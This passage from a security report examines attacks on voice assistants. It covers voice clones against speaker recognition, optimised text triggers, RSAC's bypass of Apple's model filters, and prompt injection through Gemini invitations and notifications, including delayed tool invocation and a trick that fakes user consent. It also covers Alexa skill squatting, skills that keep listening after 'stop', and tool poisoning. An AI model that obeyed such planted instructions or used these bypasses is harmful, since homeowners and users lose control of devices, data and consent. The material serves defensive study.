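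In one experiment, 304 listeners heard two recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, they answered yes about 80% of the time. They rarely answered yes for two real people with similar voices, so they were not just saying yes every time. In a second experiment, 300 listeners judged whether a single voice was real or artificial. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with 50% for guessing. The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and listeners did better with longer ones.

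Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found even less difference between clones and real voices. Their listeners labelled 58% of clones and 62% of real voices as human. When the researchers added less convincing artificial voices, the figures rose to 70% and 72%. They had removed breaths and other noises from all the recordings, which may have taken away useful clues.

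Listeners in both studies judged strangers' voices. An owner's partner might notice an odd rhythm or unusual word choice, but neither study tested this. Lavan and colleagues collected their data in October 2024, and newer clones are probably harder to spot.

### What the makers say voice recognition is for

None of these experiments used Alexa, Google's speakers or Siri, so the makers' instructions are the best guide to how far owners can rely on voice recognition in these products.

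Amazon gives the most direct warning. Its guide for developers of Alexa apps, *Add Personalization to Your Alexa Skill*, says "Personalization isn't authentication" and tells them not to use personalization to handle sensitive information. Alexa gives the app a confidence level for each recognised speaker. Levels below 400 mean that Alexa identified the person by voice alone, while 400 means that the person also gave a PIN. According to Amazon's *Add PIN Confirmation to Alexa Skills*, users must set up both the PIN and a voice profile. A voice clone cannot supply the PIN by itself, but if the owner says the PIN aloud, a recording could capture both the PIN and the voice.

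Amazon says in *What Is Alexa Voice ID?* that customers can use Voice ID to ensure that only recognised household members place orders. This should stop a visiting child from ordering toys, but a cloned voice might pass the check.

Some requests work without a cloned voice. In one of Amazon's examples for developers, a guest asks an Alexa speaker to book a ride. Alexa doesn't recognise her, so the app books it through the owner's account. Voice recognition adds little protection if an app uses the owner's account for unrecognised voices.

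Google Assistant treats an unrecognised speaker as a guest and withholds personal results. But if no one has registered a voice and the person who set up the device has allowed personal results, anyone can get them. Google also warns that someone who sounds like the owner might be able to send an email or view the calendar. Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices* also covers the newer Gemini for Home assistant and presents voice recognition as a way to personalise it. The page omits the warning but does not indicate that the newer assistant has solved the problem.

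Apple's HomePod lets an owner whose voice it recognises control secure accessories, including door locks. If the owner has also turned on Personal Requests, they can read and send messages, make calls and check their calendar. GearBrain's *Apple HomePod* quotes an older warning from Apple that Siri might confuse children or people with similar voices.

Apple's HomePod has a check that does not depend on the voice. For some requests, it sends a notification to the owner's iPhone and waits for them to authenticate there. An attacker using a cloned voice would fail this check unless they also had the phone. However, Apple says only that HomePod "might" require authentication for "some requests", so an owner cannot tell from this which actions it protects. Apple's *Set up voice recognition and Personal Requests* adds that the owner gets a notification after HomePod has carried out a personal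 request. This is too late to stop a message from being sent, but it lets the owner find out.

### How a machine search finds strange text

Someone who plants an instruction in an email would normally write it in plain language, which a suspicious reader or a filter may recognise. A machine search does not need the text to make sense. It looks for a trigger, a string of tokens that makes the model follow the attacker's instruction. If *c* is the surrounding input, *i* the instruction and *y* the response the attacker wants, the search tries to find the trigger *t* that maximises

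average of log *P*(*y* | *c*, *i*, *t*)

As in AudioHijack, the average covers many different inputs, so that the trigger does not depend on the wording of one app or email. Here it also covers many instructions.

Text is harder to search than sound because a program can change a sound slightly but can only replace a token with a different one. A common method starts with arbitrary tokens and uses the gradient to estimate which replacements are promising. The program tries some of them on the model, keeps the best and repeats. The formula doesn't reward grammar or meaning, so the search often ends with a jumble of words, symbols and fragments of code. The model responds to the jumble because its training has made it sensitive to many patterns in text, including some that mean nothing to people.

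In 2024, Dario Pasquini and two colleagues described a trigger of this kind, which they called a Neural Exec. It consists of one string placed before the attacker's instruction and another placed after it. Together they push the model to follow that instruction and ignore its original task. The attacker can reuse the strings with other instructions without repeating the search. The trigger also works inside ordinary text, which helps it get past automatic checks and makes people less likely to notice it.

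Attackers can direct a similar search at the voice check. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* describes Fake-Bob, a method that estimates a speaker recogniser's threshold and gradient without access to its internal workings. The attacker adjusts a recording of one person until the recogniser accepts it as someone else. Unlike a cloned voice, the adjusted recording does not have to sound like the owner to a human listener. The search is easier when the recogniser returns a numerical score, but a smart speaker usually reveals only whether it accepted the request.

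### RSAC's attack on Apple's on-device model

RSAC's *Rotten Apples* describes an attack on the small language model that Apple builds into its operating systems and lets apps use for their own features. As far as RSAC could determine, one filter checks every request to the model and another checks the response. If either filter finds unsafe content, the request fails. The researchers imagined an app that gives the model emails, web pages or PDFs to process, and an attacker who controls part of that material.

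The attackers used a Neural Exec to make the model follow their instruction. They also used an old text-encoding trick to hide an offensive sentence from the filters while keeping it readable on the screen.

The researchers ran 100 tests. Each combined a randomly chosen task, such as changing a text to American spelling, with ordinary text from Wikipedia and an offensive string that the attack was meant to make the model produce. In 76% of the tests, the model returned the attacker's string despite its own training and both filters. With only 100 tests, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way.

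The researchers did not steal any data or make an app take an action. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* says that an attacker might have reached health data in a fitness app or family videos in an editing app. As *Rotten Apples* acknowledges, such harm is possible only if the app's developer has given the model access to the data or to functions that can use it. The tests used Apple's interface for app developers, so they did not show that an attacker could control Siri.

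For a voice assistant, the trigger is a greater concern than the encoding trick. The trick relies on how text looks on a screen, so the answer would probably be nonsense when read aloud. An attacker may not need the trick to open a door or forward a message anyway, since neither request is offensive. RSAC did not report how often the trigger worked without the trick, or explain how the researchers obtained a trigger for a model whose weights, as far as they knew, users could not read. A trigger prepared on a similar public model may have carried over, as AudioHijack's recordings did.

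RSAC estimated that 100,000 to more than 1 million people were already using apps that could expose them to the attack. It based this on the number of App Store reviews, assuming that between 0.5% and 5% of customers write one. That range alone changes the estimate tenfold. The estimate includes everyone who could have been affected, whether or not anyone attacked them.

RSAC reported the problem to Apple on 15 October 2025. Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, which it released on 24 March 2026. RSAC has not published a success rate for the updated systems, so it is unclear how well they would resist a different trigger.

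### What criminals have done

RSAC found no evidence that anyone had used its attack outside the laboratory, but attackers have already used voice cloning in the real world. Barrington and colleagues describe a case from January 2024 in which a cloned voice of President Biden told an estimated tens of thousands of voters not to take part in the New Hampshire primary. The man who made the recording received $150 for it and used a service that cost as little as $5 a month.

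Criminals in the United Kingdom have used cloned voices to set up payments. National Trading Standards' *Phone scams take sinister twist as victims’ voices cloned* describes an organised operation that begins with a call about a "lifestyle survey", in which the caller collects personal, health and financial details. The criminals later use a clone of the victim's voice to fake consent for a direct debit. The business believes it is dealing with its customer, and an attacker would want to deceive a voice assistant in much the same way.

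Other criminals use artificial voices to deceive the person who holds the money. *Deepfake voice fraud dupes Swiss businessman into transferring millions* (Biometric Update) describes one case. ABA Banking Journal describes callers who pose as banks, payment companies or the police to get account details from customers and employees.

None of these accounts describes criminals using a cloned voice or an optimised instruction against a household assistant or a company's AI phone agent, and documented cases are hard to find. The lack of reports is weak evidence that such attacks have not happened, because victims may not notice them. The Independent's *How criminals are using AI to clone victims’ voices* reports that victims of the direct-debit fraud often did not realise that money was leaving their accounts. Those victims could check their bank statements, but someone whose smart speaker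 acted on a cloned voice might have no record beyond a notification on their phone.

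## Instructions hidden in invitations, mail and messages

An attacker can put a plain-language instruction in an invitation, email or chat message to the owner and wait for the assistant to read it. This requires no cloned voice or machine search. Google's Gemini has the fullest public record of such attacks. Researchers have been reporting them to Google since 2023, and people later found ways around several of Google's fixes.

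### What an invitation could do

In an August 2025 study, Nassi and colleagues hid instructions in invitation titles, email subject lines and the names of shared documents. When the victim asked about upcoming meetings, Gemini's calendar agent fetched the attacker's title along with the genuine ones.

The invitation first has to reach the calendar. Google lets users have invitations added to their calendar from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they reply to the email. Nassi and colleagues assume, without having checked, that most people keep the default setting. They also point out that the stricter settings do little against a spouse, a boss or a former friend, who may have the strongest reasons to track someone or get into their home.

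The victim may never hear the malicious title. According to Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini*, the agent showed and read out only the first five of the day's meetings and hid the rest behind a "Show more" button, but the model still processed all of them.

Nassi and colleagues list 14 attacks in five classes.

| Class | What the planted text does | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Changes Gemini's answers in the current conversation | Abusive speech; spam; phishing |
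| Long-term memory poisoning | Changes what Gemini stores between conversations | Disinformation |
| Tool misuse | Makes the agent that read the text use another of its own tools | Deleting or adding calendar entries |
| Automatic agent invocation | Sets off a different agent | Opening windows; switching on a boiler; switching lights |
| Automatic app invocation | Opens another app on the phone | Downloading a file; locating the user; streaming video through Zoom; leaking meeting titles; leaking emails; spreading a worm |

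In the last two classes, the attacker gains powers unrelated to the calendar through other agents and apps. The home agent can control windows, for example, and Zoom usually has access to the camera even if Gemini itself does not. To steal meeting titles, the researchers had Gemini open a web address that contained six of them. The visit also revealed the phone's IP address and therefore its rough location. The app attacks worked only on Android, where the operating system lets Gemini launch other apps.

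The evidence is better for some of the 14 attacks than for others. Nassi and colleagues say they recorded videos of them all, but they took the disinformation attack from another researcher's work without repeating it, and they present phishing as an extension of their spam demonstration. They describe the worm, which would steal the victim's contacts and email itself to them, as something an attacker could build. The researchers ran all the experiments on their own accounts and don't say how often each attack failed.

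### Instructions that wait

Gemini already had rules meant to prevent this. Only the central model could start an agent, and agents did not share their working text. But the central model needed the calendar agent's output to answer the user, and that output contained the title the attacker had written.

Google had also restricted what Gemini could do just after reading untrusted content. In November 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested this restriction on Google Bard, as Gemini was then called. His blog post, Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*, describes how planted text could make the assistant look up flights, hotels and videos, but not open the user's mail or documents. He then found that the restriction covered only one turn of the conversation (a request and its response), so he planted an instruction for the next turn. When the user asked another question, Gemini searched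 their files and displayed one of the documents.

In delayed tool invocation, the user asks the assistant to read something that an attacker wrote. The text adds an instruction to the conversation to perform a certain action if the user later replies in a certain way. When the user does, the model treats the action as the user's own request. No untrusted content arrives in that turn, so a check limited to the current turn doesn't detect the attack.

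The reply can be something people say all the time. Nassi and colleagues mostly used a word of thanks, so a user who thanked the assistant for reading out their calendar could unknowingly turn on the boiler. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes a later attack, in which Rehberger hid an instruction in a document and asked Gemini for a summary. The summary ended with an offer to tell the user more, and either accepting or refusing it would make Gemini store false facts about the user, including that they were 102 years old.

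Rehberger reported the memory attack in December 2024, and Google rated its likelihood and impact as low. He replied that the effect on an individual could still be significant, since a false memory can influence later conversations. Techzine reports that Google had restricted the links that could carry stolen data out of a conversation, but did not address delayed tool invocation itself because no known way to steal the data remained.

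That decision made some sense while Gemini's tools mostly looked things up. Rehberger had warned in his first post that the danger would grow once the tools could also write or send things. By the time of the invitation study, they could open windows in a user's home, which an attacker can exploit without getting any data out.

### How the researchers scored the risk

Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the risks as high, very high or critical, using a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They graded each attack for impact and likelihood, then used a grid to combine the two grades.

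For impact, they graded the possible financial, operational, safety and privacy damage from negligible to critical and kept only the worst of the four grades:

*Impact* = max(*financial*, *operational*, *safety*, *privacy*)

For likelihood, they averaged six scores between 0 and 3, with higher scores for easier attacks:

*Likelihood* = (*equipment* + *expertise* + *opportunity* + *knowledge* + *time* + *interaction*) / 6

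Nearly all the attacks received the same six scores, which average 2.5. The attacker needs only a laptop (3), a graduate's computing skills (2), the victim's email address (2) and less than a day to prepare (3), and can attack at any time (3). The victim has to make an ordinary request (2). Phishing averaged 2.17 because the victim also has to type in their details.

This is the relevant part of the grid.

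| Likelihood | Minor impact | Moderate impact | Severe impact | Critical impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (2.4 to 3.0) | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely (1.8 to 2.4) | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely (1.2 to 1.8) | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely (0.6 to 1.2) | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |

The 73% is slightly higher than the share in the researchers' own list, but the difference is too small to matter. They list four critical risks, two very high and four high, which makes 10 of 14, or 71%. They may have counted the Zoom attack twice, since their table has separate columns for the invitation and email versions, which would make 11 of 15, or 73%.

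The choice of grades matters more. An average of 2.5 is only just inside the "very likely" band, but if every attack dropped by one likelihood grade, the same ten would still rate high or above. If all the attacks were only moderately likely, the number would fall to six, or 43%.

The impact grades are easier to dispute. The scale classes switching off someone's lights as a moderate safety impact, although it describes the surroundings as "negligibly affected". The worst of the four grades determines the result, so a stranger switching on the lights is rated a high risk. If the lights, the boiler and the abusive speech counted as minor, the share would be 7 of 14, or 50%. The researchers gave the window attack the top grade because somebody might photograph the occupant through the opening, and rated the danger of burglars one grade lower.

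"Likelihood" is also a misleading name for an average of six measures of how easy an attack is. The researchers call it "likelihood/practicality" in one heading, and "practicality" is the better word. The formula leaves out how many people would want to carry out the attack and how often Gemini would follow the hidden instructions. The percentage also depends on how the researchers divided up the list, because the windows, the boiler and the lights count as three attacks but use almost the same method. The 73% is therefore a poor guide to a Gemini user's chance of being attacked. It does support the researchers' main claim, that an ordinary programmer with a laptop could have carried out several harmful attacks.

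Nassi and colleagues then rescored the attacks, assuming Google had adopted five defences, including stricter separation between agents, limits on chains of tool calls and confirmation before actions that follow from outside data. They judged that an attacker would now need doctoral-level skill in AI, a cluster of graphics processors, inside knowledge of the defences and several months of work. The new likelihood score was 7/6 (about 1.17), and no risk remained above medium.

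The cut-off does matter here, because "unlikely" ends at 1.2 and a single extra point would move every attack up a grade, returning six of them to high. The researchers also based the new scores on judgement and did not test the defences. One of them, Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach, soon attacked the protections that Google had actually installed, which overlapped with the assumed ones, and got past them by trial and error.

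### Google's first round of repairs

The researchers reported the invitation attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and the company asked for 90 days to respond. In June, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) described its protections. Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files and remove them before Gemini responds. Google also adds text around outside content to remind the model to stick to the user's task. Other software removes suspicious links, and Gemini asks the user to confirm certain risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event. When a defence blocks something, the user sees a notice.

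Nassi and colleagues ran their techniques on the live product. Google's reply, which they printed in their paper, thanked them but called the techniques "theoretical". Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025) more accurately called the study "really good research on practical attacks".

Google said it had checked the repairs by rerunning the researchers' attacks along with many variations, but it gave no success rates from before or after the repairs. Such a check shows that known attacks and similar ones now fail, but an attacker who studies the new defences may do better. SecurityWeek reports that when attackers adapted to the defences of Gemini 2.0 in earlier tests, their success rate rose in 16 of 24 cases. Google DeepMind (2025) describes an automated system that keeps attacking Gemini for this reason.

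The repairs stopped the old method. When Yair planted an instruction to open a window after the user's next "yes" or "thanks", Gemini refused every time, though he does not say how many times he tried. Google had also begun checking web addresses against its Safe Browsing list before Gemini opened them.

### Messages from people the owner knows

Yair moved from the calendar to the phone's notifications. On Android, Gemini can read notifications aloud and reply to them, and SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (3 June 2026) shows that a notification's text could carry instructions too. An attacker only had to trigger a notification by sending a text message or a message through WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram or Messenger. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the victim did not need a malicious app installed, and that the notification feature does not exist on iPhones or the web.

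Each messaging app has its own rules about which strangers' messages get through, and the assistant reads from all of them. This attack surface is certainly wider than that of a calendar with three privacy settings, but SafeBreach exaggerates when it calls it "effectively infinite".

The first attack used planted text, without any tools, to make Gemini announce a message that nobody had sent, such as a request from the victim's manager to upload documents to a shared folder. In another version, the attacker did not need to know the manager's name. The instruction took effect after Gemini had loaded the genuine notifications, so the attacker could have the model attribute the false message to the first real sender it found. SafeBreach demonstrated the method and says that attackers could send the same text to millions of people, but it did not test it on anything like that scale.

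The owner expects to hear the message in the assistant's voice, so the attacker does not have to imitate a manager's voice, as they would when telephoning an employee. The owner could check the notifications on the phone, but people who ask for their messages aloud are often driving or have their hands full. Having the assistant ask for confirmation would not help either, because the owner uploads the documents and the assistant takes no action that needs approval.

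### Agreement to a question the user did not notice

To open a window, Yair still had to get past the check that had blocked his delayed instructions. He compared the results of several conversations. Gemini opened the window when the user asked it to, or when the planted text made Gemini ask plainly whether the user wanted the window open and the user said yes. It refused when "yes" was only a hidden trigger and Gemini had not asked about the window.

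Yair concluded that the check probably compared the user's latest reply with Gemini's last output to see whether "yes" made sense as permission for the action. But he could not see Google's software, and a different check might have produced the same results.

If Yair was right, the check needed a question that matched the action, and an attacker could supply one as long as the user did not notice it. He calls this "fake context alignment". The planted text makes Gemini produce two questions, one about the action and one that is harmless. The user answers the harmless question, and the system takes the answer as consent to the action.

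He found two ways to keep the real question from the user. Gemini could ask it in a language the user did not speak, and the user would probably take the strange words for a glitch. Gemini could also put it in linked text, which appeared on the screen but was skipped by the speech software. With both methods combined, the user heard only a normal English question, and someone who glanced at the screen would see words they could not read.

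The weakness can be stated exactly. Let *q*₁ be the question that the system connects with the reply, and *q*₂ the question that the user believes they are answering. The reply gives consent only if

*q*₁ = *q*₂

According to Yair, the check tested whether "yes" was a sensible answer to *q*₁. The check had no information about *q*₂, which exists only in the user's mind.

SafeBreach did not test how listeners react. In a study by Liu and colleagues, volunteers usually failed to understand foreign-language commands, but the commands came from a separate loudspeaker, and people may react differently when their own assistant suddenly changes language. The version of the attack that completely hides the question does not depend on how listeners react.

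With the false consent, Yair could again operate windows, a boiler and lights through Google Home. Starting a video call required another step, because Gemini now refused web addresses that Safe Browsing did not recognise as safe. But the check was based on the reputation of the address's domain, and Gemini then followed any redirect without asking the user. In the demonstration, an address with a good reputation redirected the phone to a Zoom meeting, which the phone joined with its camera on. SafeBreach had set up the test phone so that SafeBreach's own domain led to a local server, and says that its real website never redirected anyone. A criminal would need a domain with a good reputation, which SafeBreach says almost any harmless website gains after a while.

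The attack also changed Gemini's long-term memory. Gemini stored "Danny" as the user's name when the user thought they were only confirming that they needed nothing else. Rehberger had already planted false memories through a document, but notifications made this easier because the victim did not have to open or upload anything. SafeBreach presents lasting effects as new, and they were new for its own team, whose earlier invitation attacks had failed to change the memory or schedule recurring actions. The memory belongs to the whole Google account, so a message to the phone could affect what Gemini says on the owner's computer or smart speaker.

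Yair also got Gemini to schedule a task that would read out the user's recent messages every day at 8 p.m. This may be more serious than a wrong name, because Gemini would load new text from outsiders every evening and the attacker would no longer have to wait for the user to ask about messages.

### Why spoken consent is weak

Most prompt injection works on typed and spoken assistants alike, but this attack exploited several features of speech. When Gemini's voice assistant asks a question, it opens the microphone for the answer. An attacker who controls what the assistant says can therefore start another exchange whenever the attack needs one. People can ignore a question at the end of a typed summary, but they answer a spoken one almost automatically, particularly when the assistant seems to have had an error and asks whether they are still there.

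The answer doesn't need a wake word either. Google's *100 things to try with the new Gemini for Home voice assistant* advertises this as a convenience of Gemini Live, where people can interrupt and ask follow-up questions without repeating "Hey Google". A guest or a child who answers the harmless question could therefore give the "yes" as easily as the owner.

An on-screen notice helps only if the user looks at it. When Rehberger planted false memories in Gemini, it displayed a notice with a link to the saved information, which a person at a computer had a fair chance of seeing but a driver would miss. SafeBreach recommends that developers keep track of every channel between the assistant and the user, including output that the user may not perceive. In the muted version of the attack, the conversation record contained a question that Gemini had never spoken, so anyone who later examined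 the record would find a clear request for permission followed by a clear "yes".

A spoken "yes" is part of the problem because it doesn't specify what the user is agreeing to, whereas a button on a screen usually sits next to a description of what it does. The software has to work out which question the "yes" answers, and in these attacks the attacker had written both questions. It would be much harder to trick users into giving an answer that named the action, such as "open the window". Yair's tests also suggest that Gemini could already handle such answers, since an explicit request from the user worked. But users would have to speak a full sentence every time and might find the assistant tiresome. Confirmation can still be a good defence if the question comes from software that the attacker cannot influence and the user is certain to hear it.

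Suppose the plumber's message to the example household contained such an instruction. The owner, whose hands are wet, asks the assistant to read the message aloud. The owner hears it followed by "Is that everything?" and says yes, and the assistant then unlocks the front door. Neither study opened a lock, but Nassi and colleagues list locks among the devices that Gemini's home agent can control.

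### Another repair and another attack

SafeBreach reported the notification attacks to Google on 17 August 2025, the month the invitation study appeared. Google treated them as a high priority and confirmed on 14 November 2025 that improvements to its content classifiers had stopped the injected notifications and the delayed actions. Google made the fix on its own servers, so users did not have to install anything. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used the technique outside the research.

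The classifiers filter incoming text, so they should prevent the false question from arising. SafeBreach does not mention any change to how Gemini matches a "yes" to a question, or to the rule that linked text is not read aloud. If neither has changed, an instruction that the classifiers miss could exploit both again.

Another company, the security firm Miggo, showed how an instruction might avoid recognition. It published its attack on 19 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026). Miggo also used the calendar, putting the instruction in an invitation's description. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* explains that when the user asked about their schedule, Gemini summarised their private meetings in a new calendar event, which the attacker could read.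 Gemini gave the user a harmless answer.

The stolen data stayed inside Google Calendar, so Miggo's attack did not need a suspicious link. Each step was also something a user might reasonably ask for, so a filter for malicious wording had little to detect. According to Android Authority, Miggo's head of research said the attack worked despite the changes Google made after the first SafeBreach study. Google has since blocked this attack too.

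In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes on behalf of Google's security team that indirect prompt injection "is not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on." He says Google first blocks each new attack with a quick rule, such as a text pattern or a limit on which tools can follow one another. It then generates many variants of the attack, retrains its classifiers on them, and compares the results with each defence switched on and off. Gavish says that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often, but he does not publish the rates.

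Outsiders therefore have to judge the progress from the attacks. Yair had to work harder than Rehberger, because a single delayed instruction was no longer enough and he had to get past the security check and deceive the user at the same time. But he needed neither inside knowledge nor special equipment, and the score meant to describe a well-defended assistant was based on an attacker needing both. SafeBreach concludes that notification attacks can work "reliably", which is more than its evidence supports, because it published videos but no success rate over many trials. The videos show that each attack could work, which is reason enough to repair the flaw, but they don't show how often it would.

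Users who do not want to rely on the next fix can limit what Gemini reads by disconnecting its Utilities app or withdrawing its permission to read notifications. Kaspersky, which sells security software, also suggests turning off message previews so that notifications do not show the text of messages. These settings do not protect the calendar or the mailbox, which have their own settings. They also stop Gemini from reading messages aloud, as it did with the plumber's message for the owner in the kitchen.

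## Third-party apps as a source of risk

In the attacks on Gemini, legitimate apps passed an attacker's text to the assistant. An app can also be a risk itself, because its developer is malicious or built it badly. Most of the early evidence comes from Alexa, which Amazon opened to outside developers in 2015. Amazon calls these developers' apps "skills".

An Alexa skill is a third-party app that works as a web service, usually on a server its developer controls. When someone speaks to Alexa, Amazon's software turns the speech into text, identifies the skill the person wants and sends the request to that skill's server. The server returns a reply, which Alexa reads out. Since 2017, users have not had to install a skill first, because Alexa enables one automatically when it hears the right name. As a result, Alexa can mishear a word and start an unknown developer's app.

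### Names that sound alike

*Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2018) measured how predictably Alexa mishears words. The researchers took recordings of 60 Americans saying the same 188 words and sent each recording to Alexa 50 times. Alexa identified the word correctly 68.9% of the time. Many of its mistakes varied from one attempt to the next, but it misheard 24 of the words more than half the time, usually as the same wrong word. In an attack the researchers call skill squatting, an attacker gives a skill that wrong word as its name, and Alexa may then open it when someone asks for the real skill.

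The researchers tested 27 pairs of names in a private developer environment, so that no ordinary user could open an impostor by accident. They made about 150 requests for each pair. Alexa opened the impostor at least once in 25 pairs, and more than half the time in 18. Requests for "Coal" always opened "Call". These results may not apply to the many skills with longer names, because single short words are hard to recognise. The 24 words gave the researchers only 31 existing skills to imitate, although a longer word list would have produced more.

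Some errors depended on who was speaking, so an attacker could choose a name that mostly affects one group. Requests for "Pal" opened an impostor called "Pow" 66% of the time for speakers from the Midland region of the United States, compared with 38% overall. Similar names already caused confusion without an attacker. A user of Phish Geek, a skill about the rock band Phish, complained in a review that it offered facts about fish. Another developer had published a skill called Fish Geek.

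*Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that works even when Alexa hears every word correctly. Alexa opened the skill with the longest name that matched the request, so an attacker could register the target's name with "please" on the end. In a survey of 156 owners of Amazon and Google speakers, more than 85% said they would use natural phrasing to open a skill, such as adding "please", and 28% had opened a skill by mistake. When the researchers tried the attack against ten Alexa skills, the impostor opened every time. Google's assistant resisted that version, but it opened all ten impostors when the researchers misspelled the extra word so that it sounded the same.

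The researchers also published four imitations of a popular Alexa skill that plays sleep sounds, and a fifth skill with an unrelated name for comparison. All five played real sounds and collected no personal information. In three weeks, 325 people used the imitation with "please" in its name and 200 used the comparison skill. Different names may attract different numbers of people, so the users' behaviour is better evidence of confusion. Users of the imitation left without playing anything an average of 0.73 times each, compared with 0.11 times for the comparison skill. They also asked twice as often for things the skill didn't offer. Some of them clearly thought they had opened the popular skill.

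### Skills that pretend to stop

A hostile skill could keep running after the user told it to stop. When Zhang and colleagues studied Alexa, it passed nearly everything the user said to the open skill, including the word "stop", and relied on the skill to close itself. They found that 91% of Alexa users said "stop" to end a skill, while only 14% said "exit", which Alexa handled without the skill.

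A skill could say goodbye and keep running silently, receiving the text of whatever people said next. A skill built by researchers could stay open for at least 102 seconds on Alexa and 264 seconds on Google's assistant, and longer if anyone in the room spoke. A light on the speaker showed that it was still listening, but 78% of the owners surveyed relied mainly on a spoken goodbye or on silence to know when a skill had finished.

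A skill could also pretend to hand the user over to another skill. Someone who asks for their bank's skill in the middle of a quiz might then give their details to the quiz's developer. In the live test, users tried to switch to another skill in 52 of 9,582 requests and to stop the current one in 485, so a dishonest developer could have exploited about one request in eighteen.

Zhang and colleagues built a detector for this. It checks whether a skill's reply resembles one of the assistant's own announcements, and whether the user's words seem meant for the skill or for the assistant. It caught all 25 attacks they staged. In real conversations, it flagged 341 requests as attempts to leave the skill, correctly in 326 cases. The researchers could not tell how many such requests it missed.

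Security Research Labs (SRLabs), a company in Berlin, soon showed that such apps could still pass review. Naked Security's *Alexa and Google Home phishing apps demonstrated by researchers* (2019) describes eight apps that SRLabs placed in Amazon's and Google's stores, disguised as horoscopes or random-number generators. Among other tricks, they kept listening after they seemed to have closed, or announced a fake update and asked for the user's password. Amazon and Google blocked the apps, but SRLabs tested both platforms again six weeks after going public and reports in *Smart Spies* (2019) that the attacks were still possible.

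### What Amazon's review missed

In the largest of these studies, *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues (2021) collected data on 90,194 skills from Amazon's stores in seven countries. They also submitted their own skills to see what Amazon would approve. Amazon let them publish under the names Microsoft, Samsung, Withings and Ring, even though Amazon itself sells Ring products, but a reviewer stopped them from using Philips. The researchers concluded that Amazon relied on individual employees to notice false names.

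An impostor could use exactly the same name as another skill, because Amazon let skills share invocation names. In the American store, 9,948 skills shared a name with at least one other skill, and 81 used "space facts". Alexa usually chose the skill with more ratings, but the researchers point out that a skill may have more ratings because Alexa keeps choosing it. They published two skills with the same name, the newer of which also asked users where they lived. Alexa opened the newer one on all three of their test accounts.

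The most serious gap was that developers could change a skill's behavior after Amazon had approved it. Amazon reviewed a skill again if the developer changed its settings or the phrases it understood, but not if the developer changed the code on the server. Lentzsch and colleagues published a trip-planning skill that could accept a phone number but never asked for one. After Amazon approved it, they changed the server's replies so that the skill asked for the user's number. Amazon has a permission system for such data, but a skill could avoid it by asking aloud. The researchers found 166 skills that asked this way, 99 of them without a privacy policy. Alexa used the same voice for every skill, so users could easily think that Amazon was asking.

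Another team had already made similar changes to its own skills. *"Are you home alone?" "Yes"* (2020) reports that the changes went undetected "for a long time". SC Magazine's *Malicious voice apps can turn Alexa and Google Home devices into spies* lists changes made after review among the biggest weaknesses SRLabs found.

None of this shows that criminals were using skills. Lentzsch and colleagues found 85 pairs of names similar enough to confuse Alexa but no systematic abuse, and some developers had published variants of their own skills. The researchers acknowledge that Amazon may have removed hostile skills before they collected their data. The 2020 study also found no one exploiting the weaknesses, but a skill that misbehaves for a day and then returns to normal would be hard to catch.

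It is unclear what Amazon changed. Threatpost (2021) reports that the company rejected the claim that skills posed a security threat. Ruhr-Universität Bochum, where some of the researchers worked, says that Amazon confirmed some of the problems and was working on countermeasures. Neither source names a countermeasure. Amazon's clearest public action was to block SRLabs' apps, which left the underlying weaknesses in place.

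### When a language model chooses the app

Alexa matched a request to a skill mainly by name, whereas a language model relies on app makers' descriptions. The owner can ask for a taxi without remembering the taxi app's name, so similar names should matter less.

Even an honest developer has a reason to write a description that makes the model more likely to choose their app. Some Alexa developers published the same skill under two spellings, probably so that Alexa would choose it more often. NowSecure, which tests the security of mobile apps, warns businesses that they may lose contact with customers if Siri's new AI features cannot use their apps. A reviewer would have to decide when a flattering description becomes an attempt to take requests meant for competitors.

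A dishonest app maker can put an instruction in a tool's description, an attack called tool poisoning. In 2025, Luca Beurer-Kellner and a colleague demonstrated it with tools that use the Model Context Protocol. Tool poisoning can affect more requests than a hostile Alexa skill, which could do nothing until someone opened it. If an assistant loads all its tool descriptions at the start, the text from a recipe app is already in the model's input when the owner asks it to let the plumber in. Each added app then adds another outsider's text to every request.

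In *SKILL-INJECT*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) measured how well models resist a closely related attack. They studied agent skills, which are different from Alexa skills despite the name. An agent skill is a folder containing a file that tells an AI agent how to do a particular job, such as making presentations. Sometimes it also contains scripts, small programs the agent can run. The agent sees the skill's name and a short description from the start, and opens the full file when it decides the skill is relevant. Third parties write most skills and share them through online marketplaces, and few users read them closely.

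The researchers planted harmful instructions in 23 skills and paired them with ordinary tasks, which gave 202 test cases. In 76 cases, the instruction was never acceptable to follow, such as one to delete all the user's files. In the other 126, whether an agent should follow the instruction depended on the circumstances. Backing up every document to a certain server, for example, is sensible if the server belongs to the user's employer but is theft if it belongs to an attacker.

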